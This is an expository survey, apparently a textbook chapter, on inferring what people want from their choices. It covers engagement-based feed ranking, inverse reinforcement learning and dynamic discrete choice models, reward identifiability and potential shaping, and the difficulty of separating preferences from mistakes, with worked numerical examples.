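Economists disagree about whether a utility function describes the objectives that cause a person's choices or merely summarises those choices in a form convenient for prediction. Bernheim and Rangel take the second view and argue that choices should guide welfare judgements "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

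If a utility function is a summary of choices, a function that reproduces everything a person would choose can't be wrong. On this view, there is no further fact, beyond the four rows of the table, about whether the traveller really likes hotel C best. Some uncertainty remains, because we do not know which of the two purchases of rice and beans the shopper would pick if offered both. This view prevents analysts from substituting their own judgement for the person's, but it also means they can call a choice a mistake only by deciding that it should not count.

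If a utility function describes a cause, an analyst can say that someone chose badly. People often say this about themselves, for example after spending an evening scrolling through videos. But choices alone may not determine what that cause is, as Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have argued. The analyst has to add an assumption about how people choose, or a separate measure of well-being, and either could be wrong.

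The two views are closer in practice than they sound. To exclude a choice because the traveller never saw hotel C, the analyst has to know what the traveller saw. That is a fact about how the traveller chose, and the booking record does not contain it.

### Optimising for engagement

A social media platform can observe what users do but not how much they benefit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. They assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour and not from pursuing profit.

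In the model, a user looks at one item after another. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the user's impulses and they go on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise they consider whether to leave. After each item there is a probability $1-q$ that they have had enough and will get nothing more from the session. Until then, each item is worth $v$ on average, compared with $W$ for whatever else they could be doing. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected net benefit to the user, $S$, are

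$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the time until the user has had enough. The second covers the time they then spend unable to stop. If $S$ would be negative, they do not visit the platform.

Let $W = 1$, $v = 3$ and $p = q = 1/2$. The average session is 3 items long and the net benefit is 3. Suppose the platform tests two changes to its content. The first holds the user's real interest for longer, raising $q$ to 2/3. The second makes the content more compulsive, raising $p$ to 2/3. Both increase the average session to 4 items, but the first raises the net benefit to 5 and the second lowers it to 2. The two changes also produce the same distribution of session lengths, because swapping $p$ and $q$ does not affect it. A platform that records only session lengths therefore cannot tell which change was good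 for its users, however much data it collects.

Optimising for engagement makes this worse. In this example, if the platform raises $p$ for as long as sessions keep getting longer, it ends up at $p = 0.8$, where the average session peaks at 6 items and the benefit to users is zero. If $p$ goes any higher, users quit.

Engagement sometimes tracks benefit to users. If $p$ is zero, sessions get longer only when users benefit more from them. If compulsive content is also more enjoyable, benefit and engagement may rise together at first and then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use other data to find out which case applies. They also assume that the user's reflective preferences are the real ones, which is a judgement about welfare that behaviour cannot confirm.

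Researchers can ask users directly what they want to see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. The researchers asked each user whether they wanted to see posts like the top ten chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what users said they wanted on average, but a poor guide to which political posts they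 wanted.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the posts according to the users' answers. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to re-rank, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of them, so a platform with more posts to choose from might get different results.

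Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young adults to build a feed for an imagined person. The participants found the feeds they built more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. The researchers recruited only people whose behaviour already differed from their stated preferences, so the study cannot show how common this gap is.

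*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed users about what they wanted to see and built feeds from their answers. Users preferred these feeds 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When other users specified their feeds through a structured manual process, the split was 33% to 28%, too close to show a real preference. People's statements about what they want are also data, but their usefulness depends on how researchers ask.

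## Inferring rewards from behaviour over time

People often choose an action because of what it leads to. A student may take a dull course because a career requires it, and a driver may join a slow road to reach a fast one. The shopper in the last section got the whole benefit of the rice and beans from the purchase itself. When some of the benefit comes later, an observer also has to work out how much comes from the action itself and how much from what follows.

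### One model from two fields

Economists and machine learning researchers describe this situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. The agent values a reward one step away at a fraction $\beta$ of the same reward now. In a 1987 study by John Rust, the state is the mileage of a bus engine, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. The engine costs more to run as its mileage rises, and replacing it is expensive but resets the mileage.

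The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value $V$ of the state it leads to:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Real people do not always do the same thing in the same state. Softmax choice allows for this by making better actions more likely but not certain:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

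An agent choosing between two actions picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 98% of the time if it is worth 4 more. Researchers cannot separate the size of the rewards from the randomness of the choices using the data, so they fix the randomness and measure rewards in the resulting units.

In econometrics, this is a dynamic discrete choice model. The agent always takes the best action, but the value of each action includes a random taste that the agent knows and the researcher does not. If these tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices follow a softmax rule. In machine learning, a common version of inverse reinforcement learning gets the same rule by assuming that the agent receives a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the two models use the same scale, the same reward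 gives the same policy and the same distribution of data in both. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the data whether an agent who sometimes takes the worse-looking action has a hidden reason or simply likes variety. The ambiguity does not matter for predicting choices, because the two models make the same predictions in every environment.

Economists infer rewards mostly to predict the effects of new public policies, as in the Danish car tax study. Machine learning researchers infer them to train agents on tasks such as scrambling an egg, where a reward is hard to write by hand. Imitation learning copies only the demonstrator's policy, which gives no guidance once the environment changes, but a reward might.

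Inverse reinforcement learning can predict behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a 2008 study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in which the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data. Predicting well in a new environment is harder, because it depends on finding the right reward among the many that fit the data.

### Many rewards for one policy

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

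$$\log \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

Choice probabilities therefore determine only the differences between action values in the same state, not the values themselves or how each value divides into immediate reward and future benefit. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions in each, there are $|S||A|$ unknown rewards but only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent choice probabilities, which is one too few for each state.

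This count assumes that the researcher knows $\beta$ and the agent's beliefs about where actions lead. Otherwise, even more is unknown. Sometimes researchers can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed the reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what the servers believed about their chances with different serves.

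A small example shows how the ambiguity arises. From state S, an agent can go left to state L for a reward of 1, or right to state R for a reward of 0. From L and R, the only action is to return to S, which gives a reward of 0. Let $\beta = 0.9$. Since L and R have the same value, going left is worth 1 more than going right, and the agent goes left 73% of the time.

Now take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

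$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

This change is called potential shaping. Let $h(L) = -10$ and $h = 0$ elsewhere. The reward for going left is now $1 - 9 = -8$, and the reward for returning from L is 10. The 10 comes one step later, so it is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ at the time of the choice, which offsets the 9 subtracted from going left. Going left and returning is still worth $-8 + 9 = 1$, so the agent still goes left 73% of the time.

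The same cancellation happens along any path. Each step adds $\beta h$ of the next state, and the following step subtracts it, so over an infinite path the total changes only by $-h$ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Kang restates a result from econometrics that this is the only ambiguity when the transition probabilities and $\beta$ are known. Two rewards then produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

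Suppose someone reroutes the left path so that it leads to R. Under the original reward, going left still gives 1 more than going right, and the agent goes left 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, the agent loses 9 by going left and never reaches L, where it would have got that reward back. Going left is now worth 8 less than going right, so the agent goes left about 0.03% of the time. Other values of $h(L)$ would give any probability between 0 and 1. No amount of data from the original environment can show which prediction is right.

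Rawat and Rust point out that a researcher can always get a perfect fit by setting the reward equal to $\log \pi(a\mid s)$. In the example, this gives rewards of −0.31 for left, −1.31 for right and 0 for each return. This reward function is a shaped version of the true one, with $h$ equal to the agent's value function $V$.

This estimate amounts to imitation learning. If the reward is $\log \pi$, then $V$ is zero in every state, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1 and $\log 1 = 0$. This is true wherever the actions lead, so the estimate predicts that the agent will not change its behaviour when the transitions change. In the rerouted example, this happens to be correct. But suppose going left leads straight back to S, so the agent can collect the reward of 1 at every step. The true reward then implies that the agent goes left 88% of the time, while $\log \pi$ still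 predicts 73%.

### Which data are enough for which use

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) apply the general condition for a use to the case of rewards. They work out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data the same, and which changes would not affect each use.

They let rewards depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. This adds a second ambiguity, which they call redistribution. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 11 for reaching A and −9 for reaching B. Since only the average affects the agent's choices, demonstrations cannot distinguish the two rewards.

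Some of their results, leaving aside rewards for transitions that never occur, are as follows.

| Data | What unlimited data leave open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of an agent that always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Choices of a softmax agent | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Exact total reward of each complete trajectory | Potential shaping with $h = 0$ in starting states | Yes |
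| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Nothing | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of trajectories | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything but their order | Not always |

Most of these data are sufficient for finding an optimal policy, which requires knowing only which actions are best in each state. Potential shaping and redistribution never change which actions are best as long as the environment stays the same. The shaped reward in the example is badly wrong about L, but an agent trained on it in the original environment would still learn to go left.

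Error-free comparisons may be insufficient because they reveal only how a person ranks the outcomes. In a one-step task with outcomes worth 0, $m$ and 10, a person who always prefers the better outcome gives the same answers whether $m$ is 4 or 6. But if the agent must choose between $m$ for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10, it should gamble when $m$ is 4 and take $m$ when it is 6.

Even a person's mistakes can help an observer infer their rewards. If the person makes errors according to the softmax formula, they make fewer when the difference in reward between two outcomes is larger, so the observer can infer the size of that difference from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise and does not hold for many other kinds.

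They also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something the other does not. For example, potential shaping changes action values but redistribution does not, while the total rewards of trajectories can reveal redistribution but miss some shaping. Most data from a single environment have similar gaps, so the paper suggests observing behaviour in several environments.

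All of this assumes that the data come from the process the model describes. Human demonstrators are rarely optimal and rarely follow the softmax formula exactly, and their systematic mistakes create a further identification problem.

### Moving to a new environment

Engineers often train robots in simulations that differ slightly from the real world. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small difference can remove every guarantee. If redistribution leaves the data unchanged, many rewards fit the data equally well. For any choice of a number for each action in each state, one of these rewards has those numbers as its averages in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

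In the example with A and B, suppose the action leads to A 60% of the time in the new environment instead of 50%. A reward of 1 for both outcomes still averages 1. Rewards of 11 and −9 now average $0.6 \times 11 - 0.4 \times 9 = 3$. Rewards of −504 and 506 fitted the old data just as well and now average −100.

The theorem covers anything that can be computed from action values, including the demonstrations of optimal and softmax agents. It does not apply if the reward depends only on the current state and action, because there is then nothing to redistribute across next states. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting rewards in this way is often just a convenience when designing a task, but a substantive assumption when inferring a person's reward. A gambler's satisfaction, for example, depends on whether the bet wins, which is part of the next state.

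Restricting rewards in this way does not remove potential shaping. The rewards in the S, L and R example depend only on the state and action, and rerouting one path was enough to make the prediction arbitrary. The theorem describes the worst case, and a learning algorithm may be biased towards simple rewards over ones like −504 and 506. But that bias comes from the algorithm, and the demonstrations provide no evidence that it is correct.

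### Anchor actions

The most common remedy in econometrics is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known, which supplies exactly the missing numbers. In the example, suppose we know that going right, returning from L and returning from R all have a reward of 0. The agent goes right 26.9% of the time, and $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$. Rearranging the softmax formula gives $V(S) = 0.9\,V(R) + 1.313$, and the return to S gives $V(R) = 0.9\,V(S)$, so $V(S) = 6.91$. We can then calculate that going left has a value of 6.60, of which 5.60 is the discounted value of being in L and the remaining 1 is the reward.

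Kang calls the anchor action a normalisation and not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". These descriptions are compatible, because an assumption that fits any softmax policy can still be false. Suppose the true rewards are 10 for returning from L and −8 for going left. A researcher who assumes that returning has a reward of 0 will fit the behaviour perfectly but estimate a reward of 1 for going left. The researcher will then predict a 73% chance of going left after the rerouting, when the true chance is 0.03%.

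Some anchoring assumptions are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can stop at any time, and the researchers assumed that stopping gives a reward of zero from then on. This let them separate how much readers enjoy the current instalment from how much they look forward to later ones. Their model predicted that a publisher could earn more by making weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones.

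### Watching the agent somewhere else

Another remedy is to collect data from more than one environment. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough.

We can easily choose environments that differ too little to identify the reward. If we also watch the agent after the left path has been rerouted to R, we can rule out the reward with $h(L) = -10$. But setting $h(S) = 1$ gives a reward of 0 for going left, −1 for going right and 0.9 for each return, and this reward predicts that the agent goes left 73% of the time in both environments, as the true reward does. If going left leads straight back to S, it predicts 64%, while the true reward predicts 88%. Observing the agent in all three environments would determine the reward up to a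 constant added to every reward.

Experiments like these are possible with an artificial agent in a simulation but much harder with people, since nobody can rearrange a person's career options to see what they would do. The researcher also has to assume that the reward stays the same across environments and that the agent understands how each one works.

### Learning the split

Machine learning researchers have also tried to separate the true reward from the shaping automatically. Adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and train the learner to fool it. In the original method, the classifier's score depends on the training environment as well as on what the expert wants. Fu and colleagues changed the score to

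$$g(s,a) + \beta h(s') - h(s),$$

in the hope that $g$ would capture the reward and $h$ would absorb the shaping.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged ant that learned to walk from demonstrations. When they disabled two of its legs, the ant trained with the original method failed completely, but the ant using the reward learned by the new method developed a crawling gait. The demonstrations contained no crawling, so a policy copied from them could not have produced it.

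The experiment shows that a learned reward can transfer, but Kang shows that the method's guarantee requires the true reward to depend only on the state, transitions to be deterministic, and training to reach an exact optimum. Chains of links must also connect all the environment's states, where two states are linked if the agent could move to either of them from a third state. If any condition fails, the shaping ambiguity can return.

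Even the S, L and R example fails the conditions. Going left and going right give different rewards from the same state, so the reward does not depend on the state alone. The links also don't connect all the states. L and R are linked because the agent can reach either from S, but S is not linked to either. The method could therefore fit the agent's behaviour exactly and still assign the wrong reward to going left.

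### Predictions that do not need the true reward

Some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that even $\log \pi$ can serve as the reward when comparing two policies, provided that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. In the example, always going left from S is worth 5.26 more than always going right under the true reward, the shaped one and $\log \pi$, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The same approach can predict what an agent will do if some options are removed, such as a treatment that a doctor may no longer prescribe.

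Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive a test for whether behaviour under a given counterfactual is identified. They find that it is identified if the researcher removes an action, or adds an amount fixed in advance to some rewards. It is generally not identified if the transitions change, if rewards change by a percentage, or if one group receives another group's rewards.

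One of their examples is a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market where demand may be high, medium or low. Entering costs 9, staying in the market has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and leaving brings in 10 from selling equipment for scrap. Economists rarely have data on all three amounts, so they usually assume that the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero. The table shows what happens under each assumption. The last three columns give the probability that the firm enters when demand is low.

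| Model | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Scrap value | No subsidy | Entry cost cut by 0.9 | Entry cost cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 9 | 5.5 | 10 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value assumed zero | −0.5 | 6 | 0 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost assumed zero | 113.5 | 0 | 120 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 99.8% |

All three models fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. They are shaped versions of each other. With $\beta = 0.95$, the second model comes from setting $h$ to 10 for a firm already in the market, and the third from setting it to −110. They predict the same effect for a subsidy of 0.9, because adding a known amount does not require knowing the original entry cost. But the size of a 10% subsidy depends on that cost. In the second model the entry cost is negative, so cutting it by 10% makes entry less attractive. In the third, the subsidy is worth more than 11, and the firm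 profits from entering and leaving repeatedly.

Rust's bus engine data have the same problem. Without further assumptions, they cannot be used to predict how often engines would be replaced if replacement cost 10% more.

Further assumptions can help if they are correct. In another test by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, demand becomes more or less likely to change, which alters the transitions. All three models still make the same correct prediction, because the firm's own actions do not affect demand and the researcher already knows how profits depend on it.

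Predicting behaviour is also not always enough to measure welfare. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the effect of a change on an agent's welfare is identified only if its effect on behaviour is, but that the effect on behaviour can be identified when the effect on welfare is not.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on American farmland. Each year, a farmer decides whether to plant crops, and switching between crops and other uses has a cost. An earlier study by Paul Scott assumed that not planting carries no such cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead estimated these costs from farmland sale prices, and rejected the assumption. They estimated that replanting a field that had crops the year before costs $1,229 an acre on average, compared with $722 under Scott's assumption.

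The two sets of estimates nevertheless predict the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, which economists use to study farm subsidies and biofuel rules. But they predict changes in opposite directions if replanting becomes more expensive, as it might under a fertiliser tax. A government could rely on Scott's model to predict the long-run effect of a change in crop returns, but not the effect of a rise in replanting costs.

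### Recommending routes

Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters. The reward reflects how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16–24%.

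Much of the ambiguity does not matter for this use. Potential shaping changes the value of every route between the same two places by the same amount, so it cannot change which route is best. The system also makes its recommendations on the same road network that the trips came from. If a city opened a new bridge, the system would have to value a route that nobody in the data had taken. It could do this well if the bridge differed from other roads only in features like distance and traffic, and if travellers valued those features in the same way everywhere. The past trips cover many different roads, so they can provide some evidence for this, but they cannot show how travellers will feel about the bridge itself.

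## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

The methods in the last section assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make consistent mistakes, such as putting off work they care about, acting on false beliefs and giving in to temptation. An observer who allows for these mistakes has to use someone's actions alone to infer both what they want and how they turn wants into actions.

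### A planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner. The planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skills and biases. A planner and reward function fit the person if the planner returns the person's actual policy when given that reward function.

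Suppose someone smokes when alone but never near their children. At least four pairs fit.

| What the smoker wants | How the smoker chooses | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke when alone and not near the children | Takes the best action | Buying cigarettes |
| To smoke near the children and not when alone | Takes the worst action | Encouraging smoking near the children |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | Nothing, since all results are equally good |
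| To quit | Gives in to cravings when alone | Hiding the cigarettes |

All four rows predict the same behaviour, though most people would find the last one the most plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any given behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. The proof is short because a planner like the one in the third row produces the same behaviour for every reward.

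An assistant that cannot tell a reward $R$ from $-R$ has no safe course of action. Its regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to the whole gap between the best and worst possible results, so at least one of the two is half that gap or more.

Observing the smoker in other situations doesn't separate what they want from their mistakes either. A second environment can rule out some rewards that differ by potential shaping, but a planner that maximises $R$ and one that minimises $-R$ behave identically in every environment.

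### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both.

Applying the planner to the reward generates the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three rows of the table come close to this minimum because each needs only a description of the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "do this whatever the reward" or "give a reward of 1 for doing this". Reversing both the planner and the reward of any pair also takes only a short instruction, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally complex.

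Pairs that are "about equally" simple can still differ greatly in probability. In the usual version of this approach, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a gap of 20 bits would make one pair about a million times as likely as the other. But the size and direction of a small gap depend on the programming language. Someone could even design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

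They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the pairs in the first three rows, because it has to specify how biased each decision is. For example, experimenters have found that people change how much they will pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that describes this bias must include its size in each case. The pairs in the first and third rows don't need this information, because nothing counts as a mistake in them. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and some people change their minds after hearing an argument.

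This shows that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If the brain contains something like goals and a process for pursuing them, the shortest program that generates the behaviour might work by simulating both. The sensible pair could then be the simplest, and the pairs in the first three rows would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it. Nobody has shown whether this is the case, but the result about opposite pairs holds either way.

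The same trick does not undermine physics. A theory could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, but physicists can test it by setting up new initial conditions and seeing what happens. By contrast, no experiment on the smoker's behaviour could distinguish the first row from the second. As argued earlier, we can ignore a difference that no data could reveal if we only want to make predictions, but this difference matters to an assistant that has to decide whether to buy the smoker cigarettes or hide them.

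### What we have to assume

The smoker might say, "I wish I could quit." This supports the last row only if we assume that the smoker is sincere and knows what they want, because speech is also behaviour, and the habit in the third row could include saying this. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

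The theorem shows that the observer needs some restriction on planners or rewards that comes from outside the behavioural data, but not that this restriction must be a value judgement. The assumption that people usually mean what they say is largely a claim about psychology, while calling a craving a mistake rather than a preference looks more like a judgement about what is good for someone.

Weak assumptions don't rule out much. If we assume only that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can reject the second row but not the first, which fits this assumption perfectly. To reject the first row as well, we have to assume that some of the smoker's actions are mistakes.

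### Predicting the mistakes too

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set aside practical obstacles to isolate the difficulty of separating what people want from the mistakes they make. He assumed unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved.

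More accurate prediction does not help separate what people want from the mistakes they make. A perfect model of a weak chess player predicts their blunders along with their good moves, so an assistant that copies the model plays just as badly. To play better, the assistant needs to know which moves to change, and we can tell it only because we already know that the player wants to win. There is no such agreed goal for running a company or designing a city.

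Christiano therefore regards the model of human error as the main part of the problem, because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour an AI system should copy and which it should improve on. Researchers usually treat errors as random noise around good decisions, but human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. A principled account of what the brain is optimising might conclude that it is reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they ask for help. Christiano also thinks progress in cognitive science might show that the question was not well defined.

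Christiano still finds goal inference promising. He thinks it can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Goal inference in such domains might also become part of a broader solution.

### When the model of the person is wrong

In practice, researchers choose a model of how people decide and then infer the reward. If the model is misspecified, it can predict people's choices well and still give the wrong reward.

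Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A second model includes the goal but wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off. It is right 98% of the time, so a researcher who selects models by accuracy will choose the first. An assistant using that model would offer the person more boring tasks.

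More detailed data might reveal the goal, since people study differently for an exam than for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but warn that understanding a mechanism does not always improve predictions. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models that used trees. One possible remedy is to give more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100.

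Steinhardt and Evans also tested a case in which the mistake is a known bias. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, and finishing earlier is slightly better. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes rational choice with random noise assigns a very high probability to the task not being worth the effort to Alice. When she does it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise and returns roughly to its initial estimate. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, which means giving costs and benefits today much more weight than those even slightly later. Every day, this can make working tomorrow look better than working today. The second model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

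No model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so we need to know which errors are tolerable. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong.

Skalse and Abate first had to decide when two reward functions are close. They use measures designed to reflect how much the difference matters for decisions, because numerical distance is a poor guide. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing which actions are best, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but have opposite signs.

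One of the models they study, Boltzmann rationality, can be wrong in ways that are harmless. It assumes that people are more likely to take an action the better it would be if they acted optimally afterwards. A researcher who fits this model will always infer that the action someone takes most often in a state is the best one there. If the most frequent action in each state really is the best, the researcher will identify the best actions correctly, even if the person's less frequent mistakes don't follow the pattern the model predicts. The estimated sizes of the rewards may still be wrong.

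The inference fails when the most common action is a mistake, as it is for Alice. Even when it succeeds, an assistant in the same environment learns from it only to do what the person usually does. An assistant meant to correct common mistakes needs a more accurate model of those mistakes.

### Fixing goals or beliefs

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that we often know part of the answer. In the tennis study from the last section, the researchers could infer what servers believed because the servers clearly wanted to win. Rawat and Rust note that the researchers also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

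In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine first observe a person doing tasks with known rewards to infer how the person thinks their actions affect the world. They then use these inferred beliefs to work out what the person wants in a new task. In one simulation, the user had false beliefs about how to move around a grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not recover this user's reward, but it could once it took the inferred beliefs into account.

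A single known task is not enough to infer what someone believes their actions will do. If they are trying to reach one target, we can explain everything they do by supposing they think every action leads straight to it. Tasks with different targets rule out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people expect only results that some available action could really produce, which made the inferred beliefs more accurate.

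They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The software could use these beliefs to work out where a player was trying to go and steer the craft there. This approach assumes that people act almost optimally given their beliefs, and that these beliefs stay the same from task to task. It therefore explains mistakes that come from misunderstanding the controls, but not those from temptation or poor planning.

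We can also assume what someone believes and infer their goals. Economists do this when they assume rational expectations, although they still need an anchor action or a similar assumption to recover the rewards. If we get the beliefs wrong, we get the goals wrong too. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Limited attention can cause the same error.

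Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example in which a known goal reveals beliefs. An agent chooses between two treatments and wants only to cure the patient. In a simple version, treatment A can work only for one type of patient and treatment B only for the other. We tell the agent the probability $\alpha$ that the patient is of the first type, and vary it. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the cure rates the agent expects for the right type of patient. The agent switches treatments when

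$$\alpha\, e_A = (1-\alpha)\, e_B.$$

If it switches at $\alpha = 1/3$, it must think A is twice as effective as B. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalises this method. If we know an agent's utility and the agent chooses almost optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not alter the environment, and it does not show whether the agent stores such a model internally.

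Now suppose we don't know the agent's goal. It may value a cure by A at $u_A$ and one by B at $u_B$, perhaps because the treatments have different side effects. It then switches when

$$\alpha\, e_A u_A = (1-\alpha)\, e_B u_B.$$

Switching at 1/3 now shows only that $e_A u_A$ is twice $e_B u_B$. The agent may think A is twice as effective, or it may think they are equally effective and care twice as much about a cure by A. If A is no more effective than B, a hospital should correct the agent's belief in the first case, but in the second there is no false belief to correct. Levine states the general result that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world, even in principle.

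### Is a more realistic model safer?

People sometimes behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Suppose a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who is just trying to get somewhere may use the pavement even if the grass is allowed. Someone who wants to teach the robot would walk on the grass to show that this is allowed. If the person uses the pavement, a robot that assumes they are teaching will conclude that the grass is forbidden, while one that takes their behaviour literally will remain unsure.

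Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that it is safer for a robot to wrongly assume that a person isn't teaching it than to wrongly assume that they are. A literal robot, which assumes no teaching, does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, because the proof assumes that the teacher's efforts help it learn. With a non-teacher, it does at least as well as a robot that expects to be taught, because its assumption is correct. So a literal robot with a teacher never does worse than a robot that expects to be taught does with a non-teacher.

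They tested this on data from 60 people who moved around a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or deducted points, so the robot had eight possible reward functions to choose from. Some participants knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. Even for them, the literal robot identified the correct reward function slightly more often than the robot designed for teaching behaviour, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result was surprising because the teaching model predicted these participants' behaviour better than the literal model did.

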